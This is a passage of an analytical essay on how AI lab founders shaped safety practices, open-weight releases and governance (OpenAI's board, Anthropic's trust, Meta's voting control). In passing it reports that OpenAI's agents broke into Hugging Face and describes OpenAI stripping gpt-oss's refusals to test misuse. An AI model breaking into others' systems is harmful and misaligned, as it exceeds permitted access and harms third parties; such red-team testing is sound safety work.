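If competition and governments had made the labs alike, their safety practices should now look similar. The most convenient way to check is the Institute's index, last published in summer 2026. The Institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. They drew on published documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert covered the areas they knew best and decided how to weigh the indicators. A company's overall score is its average across the areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and the maximum is 4.3.

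| Lab | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D+ | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |

Anthropic and xAI are American companies founded within two years of each other, and they compete for the same customers and chips. Their scores are 2.01 points apart, or 47 percent of the scale. Market pressure and American law have left room for very different practices. The labs differ least in existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. No lab scores above a D+ there, including those whose founders talk about the danger most.

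The grades also change under the same founders. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh, while Zuckerberg and Musk remained in control. Changes this large in about half a year suggest that knowing who founded a lab is at best a rough guide to what it does in any given year.

Some of the differences may come from how the Institute measures them. It relies mainly on what companies disclose and cannot verify their claims, so it may underrate secretive labs and overrate those that write good documents. The Institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe. It is also a campaigning organisation that aims to put "reputational pressure" on the labs. Companies can score higher on two of its indicators by answering its survey and by endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence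 until scientists agree that it is safe. The evidence stops in early June, so the grades do not reflect the break-in at Hugging Face.

Even perfectly accurate grades would not measure how much the founders had added, because safety-minded researchers choose where to work. Suppose two labs each employ 20 of them, and 10 move from one lab to the other. The gap between the labs grows from 0 to 20, but the industry still has 40. Leike and Schulman's moves from OpenAI to Anthropic likewise made the two labs more different without adding any safety researchers to the field, although both men may have got more done at a company that gave their work higher priority.

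## Open weights and published research

Whether a lab publishes its models is easier to check than whether it takes safety seriously, because anyone can try to download them. Openness is also a good test of founders' influence, since several of them have called it a matter of principle. If founders' convictions determine a lab's policy, it should stay the same when the lab's commercial position changes, and similar labs should differ when their founders disagree. If competition determines it, the same founder will start or stop publishing depending on whether it helps the lab.

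### Papers, code, weights and data

A lab can publish a paper explaining its method, or code that saves others some engineering. It can release a model's weights, which others can then alter by fine-tuning (further training on new examples). It can also share the training data, so that outsiders can see what the model learned from and, with enough chips, rebuild it. People often call a model "open source" when only its weights are public.

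Published papers probably affect timing more than open weights do. Google's transformer paper helped OpenAI build GPT, and OpenAI's papers later alerted its rivals. Open weights mainly change who can use and modify an existing capability.

At its launch, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents. It promised nothing about model weights or data. Its later secrecy about its methods therefore departs more clearly from that statement than does its decision to withhold its model weights.

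### OpenAI's changes of policy

In 2015, Musk argued for openness on the grounds that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group had a monopoly on its power (quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*).

Three weeks after the announcement, Hassabis wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous, and he linked to a blog post making that case. Internal Tech Emails (2026) reproduces the exchange, which led Sutskever to advise sharing less as AI came closer. In Sutskever's summary, the post's argument was that if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous group with a great deal of hardware. Musk agreed the same day.

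The founders' private commitment to openness was conditional almost from the start. In 2023 Musk complained publicly that he had named the lab "Open" AI because it was meant to be open source (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI (2024) later published an email exchange in which Musk had replied "Yup" to a proposal that the lab become less open as it got closer to building AI.

By March 2023 OpenAI was well ahead of its rivals. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, and OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that the earlier policy of sharing had been a mistake: "Flat out, we were wrong" (Fortune, 2023). But when Kahn asked him about the secrecy, he said the main reason was competition and that safety would become important later, as models grew more dangerous (*OpenAI's chief scientist says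 the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, 2023). Safety would have been the more flattering reason to give, so his answer is fairly good evidence that competition mattered more at the time.

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. Days later, somebody asked Altman online whether OpenAI would release weights too. He replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (Willison, 2025), but that some colleagues disagreed and it was not the company's highest priority. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek only partly explained the shift. They said business customers also wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI's shrinking lead made a completely closed policy harder to justify.

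That August the company released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, whose weights it had published in stages. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify the models and use them commercially, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). OpenAI published the weights and the software for running them, but described the training data only in general terms.

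OpenAI did not release the weights of its best model. It says the larger of its open gpt-oss models nearly matches o4-mini, one of its smaller paid models, on core reasoning tests. On Epoch AI's capability index, the open model scores 141, o4-mini 147, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss, 150.

Altman and Brockman were at OpenAI throughout these changes. The lab was open when it was new and needed recruits, secretive when it was far ahead, and partly open again when others were catching up. Sutskever's 2016 advice fits the move to secrecy but not the move back, since AI was closer in 2025 than in 2023. However, he had left by then, so the move back may partly reflect who remained. OpenAI's openness seems to have followed its competitive position more closely than its founders' early convictions.

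### Meta's changes of policy

Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and they leaked to the public within about a week. In July Meta released Llama 2 under its own licence, which allowed commercial use with some restrictions.

Zuckerberg defended this approach in an open letter in July 2024. He argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI more widely and be safer, and he was frank about Meta's interests. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so it lost little revenue by giving them away. He also wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed system, as Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones. Since his principles and Meta's interests both favored releasing the models, we can't tell which led to the decision.

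In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights, so people could use it only through the company. A July headline in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool* described Meta's first paid service for developers, built on Muse Spark 1.1. One of Zuckerberg's main reasons for giving models away had been that Meta didn't sell access to them, and that reason no longer applied.

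The policy then changed again. On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics card, under the Apache licence, which is less restrictive than Llama's licence was. Glimmer is a smaller model derived from Muse Spark 1.2, according to *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models* (Shah, 2026). Zuckerberg published a 14-page essay with it, arguing that the public is safer with access to advanced AI than with a few companies controlling it. He also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "soon". Meta had not made clear whether its next, more powerful model, known internally as Watermelon, would be open.

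The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) attributes the closed period to Meta's having fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. That may explain why Meta wanted a new strategy, but Muse Spark, whose weights Meta withheld, was close to the frontier. It scored 155 on Epoch's index when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro stood at 158. Meta was much further behind when it released the weights of Llama 2, which scored 113 when GPT-4 stood at 126.

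Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta, so nobody forced these decisions on him. His policy changed between 2024 and 2026, though his stated belief in openness hardly did. LeCun, a prominent advocate of open research, left Meta during that period, and he may have been responsible for some of the company's openness in the Llama years.

### Why a company gives a model away

A company can profit by making free something that its customers buy alongside its main product. If models cost nothing, people have more to spend on the chips, cloud computing or advertising that go with them. A free model also forces rivals to lower the price of their paid ones. Releasing the weights makes commercial sense if

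extra sales of other products + savings from outsiders' improvements + benefit from weaker rivals > lost sales of the model

In an invented example, the three benefits are together worth $250 million a year to a company. If it could earn only $200 million by selling the model, it gains $50 million by giving it away. If it could earn $2 billion, giving the model away costs it $1.75 billion. The further a lab's model is ahead of the best open one, the more sales the lab loses by giving it away, and a lab whose model is no better has few sales to lose.

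This fits Llama well, since Meta earned its money from advertising and few would have paid much for its model. It also fits Alibaba, which sells cloud computing.

gpt-oss fits only partly. VentureBeat (2025) asked why OpenAI would release models that earn it nothing when its paid business was booming. OpenAI says its open models complement its hosted ones, and part of the reason is probably that it lost few sales. A company that must keep its data on its own machines couldn't have used ChatGPT anyway, and might otherwise have chosen a Chinese model. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman as wanting the world to build on open AI made in the United States and "based on democratic values", which is a political reason as well as a commercial one.

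The idea that companies give models away to support their other businesses does not explain DeepSeek or xAI well. DeepSeek gives its models away but has no large advertising or cloud business for them to support. Musk's companies include a social network, which would give him some of the same reasons as Zuckerberg to give models away, but xAI has kept its leading models closed.

### Different choices in similar positions

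Epoch records how each lab released its models and how capable those models were. In the table, "hosted only" means people can use a model on the company's servers but cannot download it.

| Model | Released | Access | Score | A leading closed model then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B (Meta) | July 2023 | Open, some restrictions | 113 | GPT-4, 126 |
| R1, revised (DeepSeek) | May 2025 | Open | 142 | o3, 147 |
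| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Hosted only | 147 | o3, 147 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | Open | 146 | Grok 4, 147 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | Hosted only | 145 | GPT-5, 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 148 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | Hosted only | 155 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so small differences mean little. Still, a model's distance from the frontier doesn't determine how a lab releases it. In July 2025, Alibaba released the weights of a model about as capable as the one xAI kept closed.

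DeepSeek and xAI are a useful comparison because both started in 2023 under a rich founder and had to catch up with the same rivals. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that keeping a model closed protects a lab only temporarily, because others catch up anyway, and that a lab's lasting advantage is its people and what they have learned. He said a lab loses little by publishing and earns respect, which attracts researchers. He called openness more a matter of culture than of business and said DeepSeek would not abandon it.

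His point about researchers resembles the one Sutskever made in 2016, when OpenAI was also small and needed recruits. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek kept publishing its weights after it became famous. This is probably the best evidence in this section for a founder's conviction, though DeepSeek has not yet faced the hardest test, giving away its best model while leading the world.

Musk has praised openness for longer than Liang has. xAI has released the weights of some older Grok models, but Epoch lists Grok 4 as hosted only. Money may explain the difference between the two labs better than their founders' beliefs do. Epoch roughly estimates that xAI used more than 100 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as DeepSeek used for V3.2. A lab that spends so much has to earn it back, while DeepSeek spent less and drew on Liang's hedge fund.

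Other companies have released the weights of some models and withheld others. Alibaba withheld Qwen3-Max two months after releasing Qwen3-235B, which scores about the same but needed perhaps a third of the computing power. By August 2026, Reuters was counting a later Max model among the leading open ones (*Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Chinese start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B in November 2023, but six months later it offered the larger successor, Yi-Large, only as a hosted service.

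Mistral, a French lab, became known in 2023 for publishing small, capable models under permissive terms. In February 2024 it released its new flagship, Mistral Large, as a paid service, while continuing to publish other models. Mistral's free models seem to work partly as advertising for its paid ones. Anthropic has never published Claude's weights, even when it was well behind OpenAI. That is consistent with its founders' worries about misuse, but also with a business that has always relied on selling access.

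Founders seem to have real discretion over openness, since similar labs choose differently. But most have used it in ways that suit their finances, and founders' convictions are easiest to see when openness costs them little money.

### How far open models lag behind

The effect of releasing a model's weights depends on how far the model is behind the frontier. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

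For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open model with the highest score so far and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it repeatedly drew random samples from its test results and recalculated every model's score. Epoch treated the open model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of the samples.

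That is a generous standard. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 148 when it appeared on 27 January 2026. GPT-5 had passed that score on 7 August 2025, so by the stricter rule the lag was almost six months. The average gap in score was 8 points (90 percent interval 7 to 11), or about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

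Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap may have widened slightly. The true gap may also be larger than either figure. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve results on the public ones. The analysis *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed labs also hold back some of their most capable models, which Epoch can't score.

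The lag varies with the skill and the measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that an earlier GLM model matched GPT-5.4 on another index after 3.4 months. All these estimates are shorter than the delay in the Llama years. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, no open model matched GPT-4 on a set of unusual programming problems for more than a year, until Meta's Llama-3-405B did.

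Because open models lag behind closed ones, open releases rarely speed up the arrival of a new capability. They do let anyone use it sooner without the developer's safeguards. If GLM-5.3 is typical, a closed model's safeguards keep its cyber abilities from attackers for about half a year before a comparable open model is available to download.

### What one release changes

An open release most clearly affects who can use the model and for what. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so it runs on a good laptop, and anyone can alter it without OpenAI's permission. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese open model to defend itself because closed models came with restrictions on cybersecurity work. Attackers can also use open models to avoid those restrictions.

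A release is also very hard to undo. *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for every user in June 2026, after an American export control order. A lab that has published its weights can't do that, because it doesn't control the copies. Meta lost control of the first Llama within about a week, although Zuckerberg had not decided to release it to the public.

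This is why OpenAI tried to misuse gpt-oss before publishing it. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data and removed its tendency to refuse, as an attacker might. Even then, the model did not reach the "high" level of danger in OpenAI's scaling policy. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method. The result is reassuring about the techniques of 2025, but better techniques might make the model more dangerous, and the weights will still be available when they are invented.

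Released weights remain available, but the difference they make may not last long. When Llama 2 appeared in July 2023, one of the best open models from outside Meta was Falcon-40B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, which scores about 104 to Llama 2's 113. Alibaba's Qwen-14B reached 112 ten weeks after Llama 2's release, and Yi-34B reached 117 after 15 weeks. If those two models would have appeared anyway, Meta made that level of open capability available roughly two and a half to three and a half months earlier.

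That is probably too low, because the substitutes were not fully independent. 01.AI used Llama's published architecture for Yi-34B, though it trained its own weights. Without Llama, 01.AI would have needed another design, and fewer companies might have seen releasing weights as normal.

Later releases look even easier to replace. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba already scored higher on Epoch's index, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Within two months of DeepSeek's revised R1, Alibaba published a model that scored higher.

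Liang's decision may have mattered more for its effect on other companies' policies. Altman reconsidered OpenAI's position within days of R1's release. In February 2025 Baidu, whose chief executive had long argued that closed models were better, announced that it would open its next model. Alibaba had published good open models for more than a year without provoking such a reaction, so another open model would have had to be as impressive as R1 to have the same effect. This makes DeepSeek a better example than Meta or OpenAI of how a founder's character can affect AI's development, even though other labs soon surpassed its models.

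Governments could still take the decision to release models openly away from founders. By July 2026 Chinese authorities had met leading technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such a rule could end DeepSeek's open releases abroad, whatever Liang believes. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still led Epoch's cybersecurity ranking of open models in October, so any Chinese restrictions had not yet stopped the country's labs from publishing strong models. In the United States, Zuckerberg complains that limits on training data put American open models at a disadvantage. The Trump administration has told developers that it won't put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

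## Boards, trusts and founders' voting power

Zuckerberg could change Meta's policy on open weights twice in 2026 because nobody at the company can outvote him. The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each tried to create a body that could overrule the people running the lab. Most technology companies have no such body, so these attempts are a good place to look for an effect of the founders' character.

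The legal documents that give a founder personal power often also create structures meant to outlast the founder. The personal power lasts as long as the founder keeps the job or the shares, but the structures have to work under people the founder may never have met. The easiest way to tell the two apart is to ask what happens when the founders leave.

| Lab | Who chooses the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | If the founders leave |
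|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015–2025 | The non-profit's directors, who chose their own successors | The same directors | The directors keep their powers |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors | The company's board | The Foundation keeps its powers |
| Google DeepMind | It has no independent board | Google's management | Google picks a successor |
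| Anthropic since November 2026 | A trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three | A majority of the board | The founders' special share lapses and the trust remains |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg keeps his votes while he keeps his shares |

### What OpenAI's founders wanted

OpenAI's founders fought over control in 2017, when they were discussing a for-profit company because they had concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough money. Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit show that he wanted to appoint four directors, while the other founders would have three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or perhaps sixteen people.

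Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, refused. He reminded Musk that they had founded OpenAI partly to prevent a dictatorship based on AI, and said it would be a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. In the same email he asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether general AI was really his main motive. Musk replied that they should either leave and do something on their own or continue as a non-profit. He left the board in February 2018.

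These emails are better evidence of what the founders wanted than the 2015 plans, because Altman wrote those plans to win over a backer, while in the emails the founders were bargaining with each other in private and had something to lose. The record is incomplete, since the parties to the lawsuit chose much of what to publish. All of the founders objected to one person controlling general AI, but each was much quicker to see the danger in somebody else's control. In 2015 Altman had been willing to give five named people the final say, but two years later four of the founders could not agree to trust any one of the four with it.

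### The dismissal and return of Altman

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money but was controlled by the non-profit's board. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and the non-profit would receive anything beyond that. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. Altman owned no shares in the company and a majority of the directors could dismiss him at any time, so on paper he had less power than almost any other chief executive of a large start-up.

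The directors used their power on 17 November 2023, when four of the six voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chairman, saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board. The four were Sutskever, the technology executives Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote, signed it too. Altman had his job back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Altman returned to the board the following March, after a law firm reviewed the matter and concluded that his conduct had not required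 his removal.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman throughout. They lost because the staff could leave together for Microsoft, which already provided the chips OpenAI ran on, and the non-profit would then have been in charge of very little. The employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. But the board made its position worse by telling staff almost nothing about why it had dismissed him. It might have kept enough of them if it had explained itself well, so this one failure does not show that non-profit control could never have worked.

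If the directors had held firm, most of the researchers would probably have continued their work at Microsoft after a few weeks or months of disruption. Their models would have arrived slightly later, and the non-profit would have had no say in how anyone used them. The dispute therefore had much more to do with how AI would develop than with when it would arrive, but the board could have lost its influence over that development even if it had won.

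### The 2025 restructuring and *Musk v. Altman*

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, and the non-profit would own part of it. But the non-profit was a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could go to court to protect its assets and purpose. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control.

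The restructuring took effect that October and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26 percent of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop a model's release. In exchange, investors got ordinary shares with no limit on their returns.

OpenAI is probably the clearest case of a founding structure outlasting its founders' support. Altman helped create the non-profit and later tried to end its control of the company. The attorneys general could intervene only because he and his co-founders chose to start a charity in 2015. If they had started an ordinary company, he would have needed little more than his investors' agreement to restructure it.

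The Foundation's remaining power over the company may still be weak. When the restructuring took effect, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on the boards of both. If the company's directors approved something dangerous, the Foundation's directors would have to overrule a decision most of them had just made.

Musk had meanwhile sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of betraying the mission for which he had given money. In May 2026 the court dismissed his claims because he had filed them too late, so it did not decide whether the defendants had betrayed the mission. The case suggests that a lawsuit by a former founder is an unreliable way to enforce an early promise, because an organization can drift from the promise over years, and the deadline for suing may pass before the drift is obvious.

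### DeepMind's attempts at independence

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their principles by contract. When they sold the lab to Google in 2014, Google promised that nobody would use its technology for military purposes and agreed to set up an ethics board. Google never published the board's members or decisions. An ethics board inside a company can advise managers but cannot dismiss them for ignoring its advice.

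DeepMind's founders spent several years asking Google for more independence, including a legal structure like a non-profit's. They argued that a single company should not control such a powerful technology, but Google was paying for the research and expected to benefit from it. In 2021, DeepMind's leaders told staff that the talks had ended without an agreement.

Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. He had failed to get a structure that could restrain Google, but he gained far more personal influence over its AI. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. The decision covered all of Google and did not breach the 2014 terms, but it suggests that keeping the founder was not enough to preserve a principle he had once insisted on.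 Hassabis's role changed in August 2026, and no trust or charter gives anyone outside Google a say in who runs the lab or on what principles.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, made their own company a public benefit corporation rather than putting a charity in charge of it. Since 2023 it has also had a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission.

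The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four who held seats in October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' careers seem to fit that description, though people who mainly choose directors may not need to be experts on AI.

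Almost all of the trust's power lies in electing and removing a majority of Anthropic's directors. It cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, and would have to elect directors willing to do so (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company also states that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

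The trust's right to elect a majority of the board is useful only if the trust exercises it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director before the company went public. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected one director. The trust could elect four, but one of its seats had been empty since May. The board therefore had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and Dario, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the investors' director had sided with the founders, the trust's directors could not have outvoted them on most questions for about five months.

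### The founders' share

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), confirms reports from before the listing that its seven co-founders would have 50.1 percent of the votes. A company belonging to the founders holds a single Class F share, which carries that percentage of the total voting power on matters put to stockholders generally. The share pays nothing, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.

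The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each has a further 1.6 percent of the total vote through them. If all seven vote the same way, they have

50.1 + 7 × 1.6 = 61.3 percent

The founders' 61.3 percent of the vote decides three of the seven board seats. Only the trust votes for the other four directors, through a single Class T share that carries no vote on other stockholder matters. Before the flotation, investors had filled one of the three seats, so in effect the founders gained a seat while the trust's proportion of the board stayed the same.

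The founders and the trust can therefore block each other. Under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the company's charter normally needs approval from both the board and the stockholders, so either the trust's directors or the founders could block a sale of Anthropic to a larger company. Four trust-elected directors could outvote the other three and dismiss Amodei as chief executive, and the founders could not use their votes to replace those directors.

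Anthropic added the founders' share only late in the process, after a first confidential draft of the prospectus that left control with the trust, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Without the share, public stockholders would presumably have elected the other three directors and voted on any merger. The share protected the founders from investors and gave them a personal power they did not have under the trust alone.

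At least four of the seven founders must agree to direct the share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts this with SpaceX, which now owns xAI and whose IPO concentrated power in Musk alone.

The power becomes more concentrated as founders leave. The share lapses only when fewer than three of them have remained for 90 days, so if three remain, two people can direct just over half of the votes. After it lapses, public stockholders will elect the three directors, while the trust, which has no expiry date, will continue to elect four. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will also become staggered at that point, with only some of its seats up for election each year. This would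 slow an outside investor's attempt to win the seats the trust does not control.

So Anthropic has both a personal power that ends with the founders and a structure that continues after them. It is less clear how far the structure can restrain the founders while they are there. Thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees will receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters and disappear when the founders' share does. Thezvi says each employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many of their ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

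If thezvi is right, Anthropic has written into its rules what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when a chief executive with the staff behind him defeated the body that was supposed to oversee him. At Anthropic, the staff could do this through their votes instead of by threatening to leave. The trust would then be a check on founders only when they had lost their employees' confidence, so it would not guard against mistakes that founders and employees share. Linking votes to charitable pledges does help with one of the problems of 2023, because the employees with the most votes would have given up more of their financial interest in the result.

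### What voting control protects founders from

On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that it would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' voting power makes the promise about business pressure more credible than it would be at most listed companies, because stockholders cannot vote him out for missing a profit target.

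But people without votes in a company can still put pressure on it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. About $70 billion falls due within a year, which Anthropic could pay from the $132 billion it held before the flotation. Anthropic seems able to afford a pause of a few months, but a pause of several years would probably put it in serious trouble, however the founders voted.

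Investors seem to have accepted the founders' control readily. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its original range of $70 to $78, and they began trading at $111.50. Such control is common. According to figures cited by Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, usually so that founders could keep most of the votes.

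Another set of founders in the same position would quite likely have arranged some kind of voting control for themselves, but they would have been much less likely to give outsiders without shares the right to elect most of the board, as Anthropic did through its trust. The trust is therefore the founders' more distinctive influence on how AI develops, although nobody has yet seen it defeat them on anything important. In February 2026, while the trust was in place, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

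### Zuckerberg's votes

Meta's founder also has voting power, but the company has no equivalent of the trust. Most of Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, while the public's carry one, so he has about three fifths of the votes with roughly an eighth of the shares. He can replace any director, including one who objects to how he runs Meta's AI research. Anthropic's founders together have a similar percentage of the votes, but at least four of them have to agree, and they cannot remove most of the board.

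Zuckerberg would eventually lose control of Meta if he sold many of his shares. In October 2026 Meta announced that every share would receive a dividend of one new share with no votes. He could then sell all his new shares, half of his financial stake, without losing any votes. A stockholder challenged the plan in a Delaware court within a week. Meta had withdrawn a similar plan in 2017, days before a trial over it. But Legal 500 expects this challenge to be harder to win than a recent one against another company, because Meta's charter already gives Zuckerberg the votes.

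Meta's stockholders have often tried to change its policies by voting, but Zuckerberg's voting majority lets him defeat any proposal he dislikes. For years, some stockholders raised concerns at annual meetings about children's safety, and Meta resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle such concerns, The Straits Times reports. A board answerable to other stockholders might not have acted sooner, since children's safety may also conflict with quarterly profits. But the case shows that other stockholders can bear most of the cost of a founder's decision without being able to stop it.

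### Toner's case against trusted individuals

Toner, who lost her seat on OpenAI's board after the vote to dismiss Altman, argued in November 2026 against relying on any trusted individual. One can agree with her and still think highly of everyone who runs a lab. Altman changed his mind about the non-profit's control, Hassabis publicly endorsed ending Google's pledge on weapons, and Amodei's company withdrew its promise to pause. Each had reasons, some of them good, but anyone who had relied on the earlier commitments would have been let down.

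The problem gets worse over time. Suppose a trustworthy leader has a 10 percent chance each year of leaving, losing control or abandoning an important principle. The chance that none of these happens in ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If safety depended on the leaders of four labs, and each leader's risk were independent of the others', the chance that all four lasted ten years would be about 1.5 percent. The 10 percent figure is invented, but even at 3 percent a year the chance would be only about 30 percent.

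The best reply is that every alternative also relies on individuals. A board is a few people, and Sutskever, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, regretted it within days. Trustees can be timid, poorly informed or too fond of the founders. When the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove its last restrictions, Amodei refused within two days, while a committee trying to balance everyone's interests might well have agreed. There is also no strong regulator ready to take over. Until there is one, people who refuse to rely on any founder will still live with the decisions of whoever runs the labs, so they have reason to prefer someone conscientious.

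This reply is a good reason to care who runs a lab, but a much weaker reason to give that person unchecked power. A conscientious founder loses little by accepting a check that works, and a check matters most when people have misjudged the founder. Designing a check that works is harder than justifying one. In 2023, OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not keep the staff, and Anthropic's trust may face the same difficulty. The attorneys general did better in 2025, perhaps because their power did not depend on the agreement of OpenAI's employees.

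## Release decisions and pauses that change the date

The people who control a lab can hold back a model. That decision reflects the lab's release norms, which are part of how AI develops, but it also changes when the public gets the model and perhaps when rivals build theirs. A critic could object that "how" and "when" are then the same question, so it makes no sense to ask which one founders changed more.

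Amodei's account of why he founded Anthropic gives this objection some support. He writes that he came to ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. For him, how to build it includes holding a model back when something looks wrong and building "at the pace needed to get it right".

The objection is correct that one decision can affect both how AI develops and when it arrives, but we can still tell the two effects apart. Suppose a lab delays each model's release by a year but keeps using its models to build the next ones. The public gets each model a year later, but the frontier advances almost as fast as before. If the lab instead stops training for a year, its research stops too. In both cases, the effect on the whole field depends largely on what rivals do next.

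### GPT-2 in 2019

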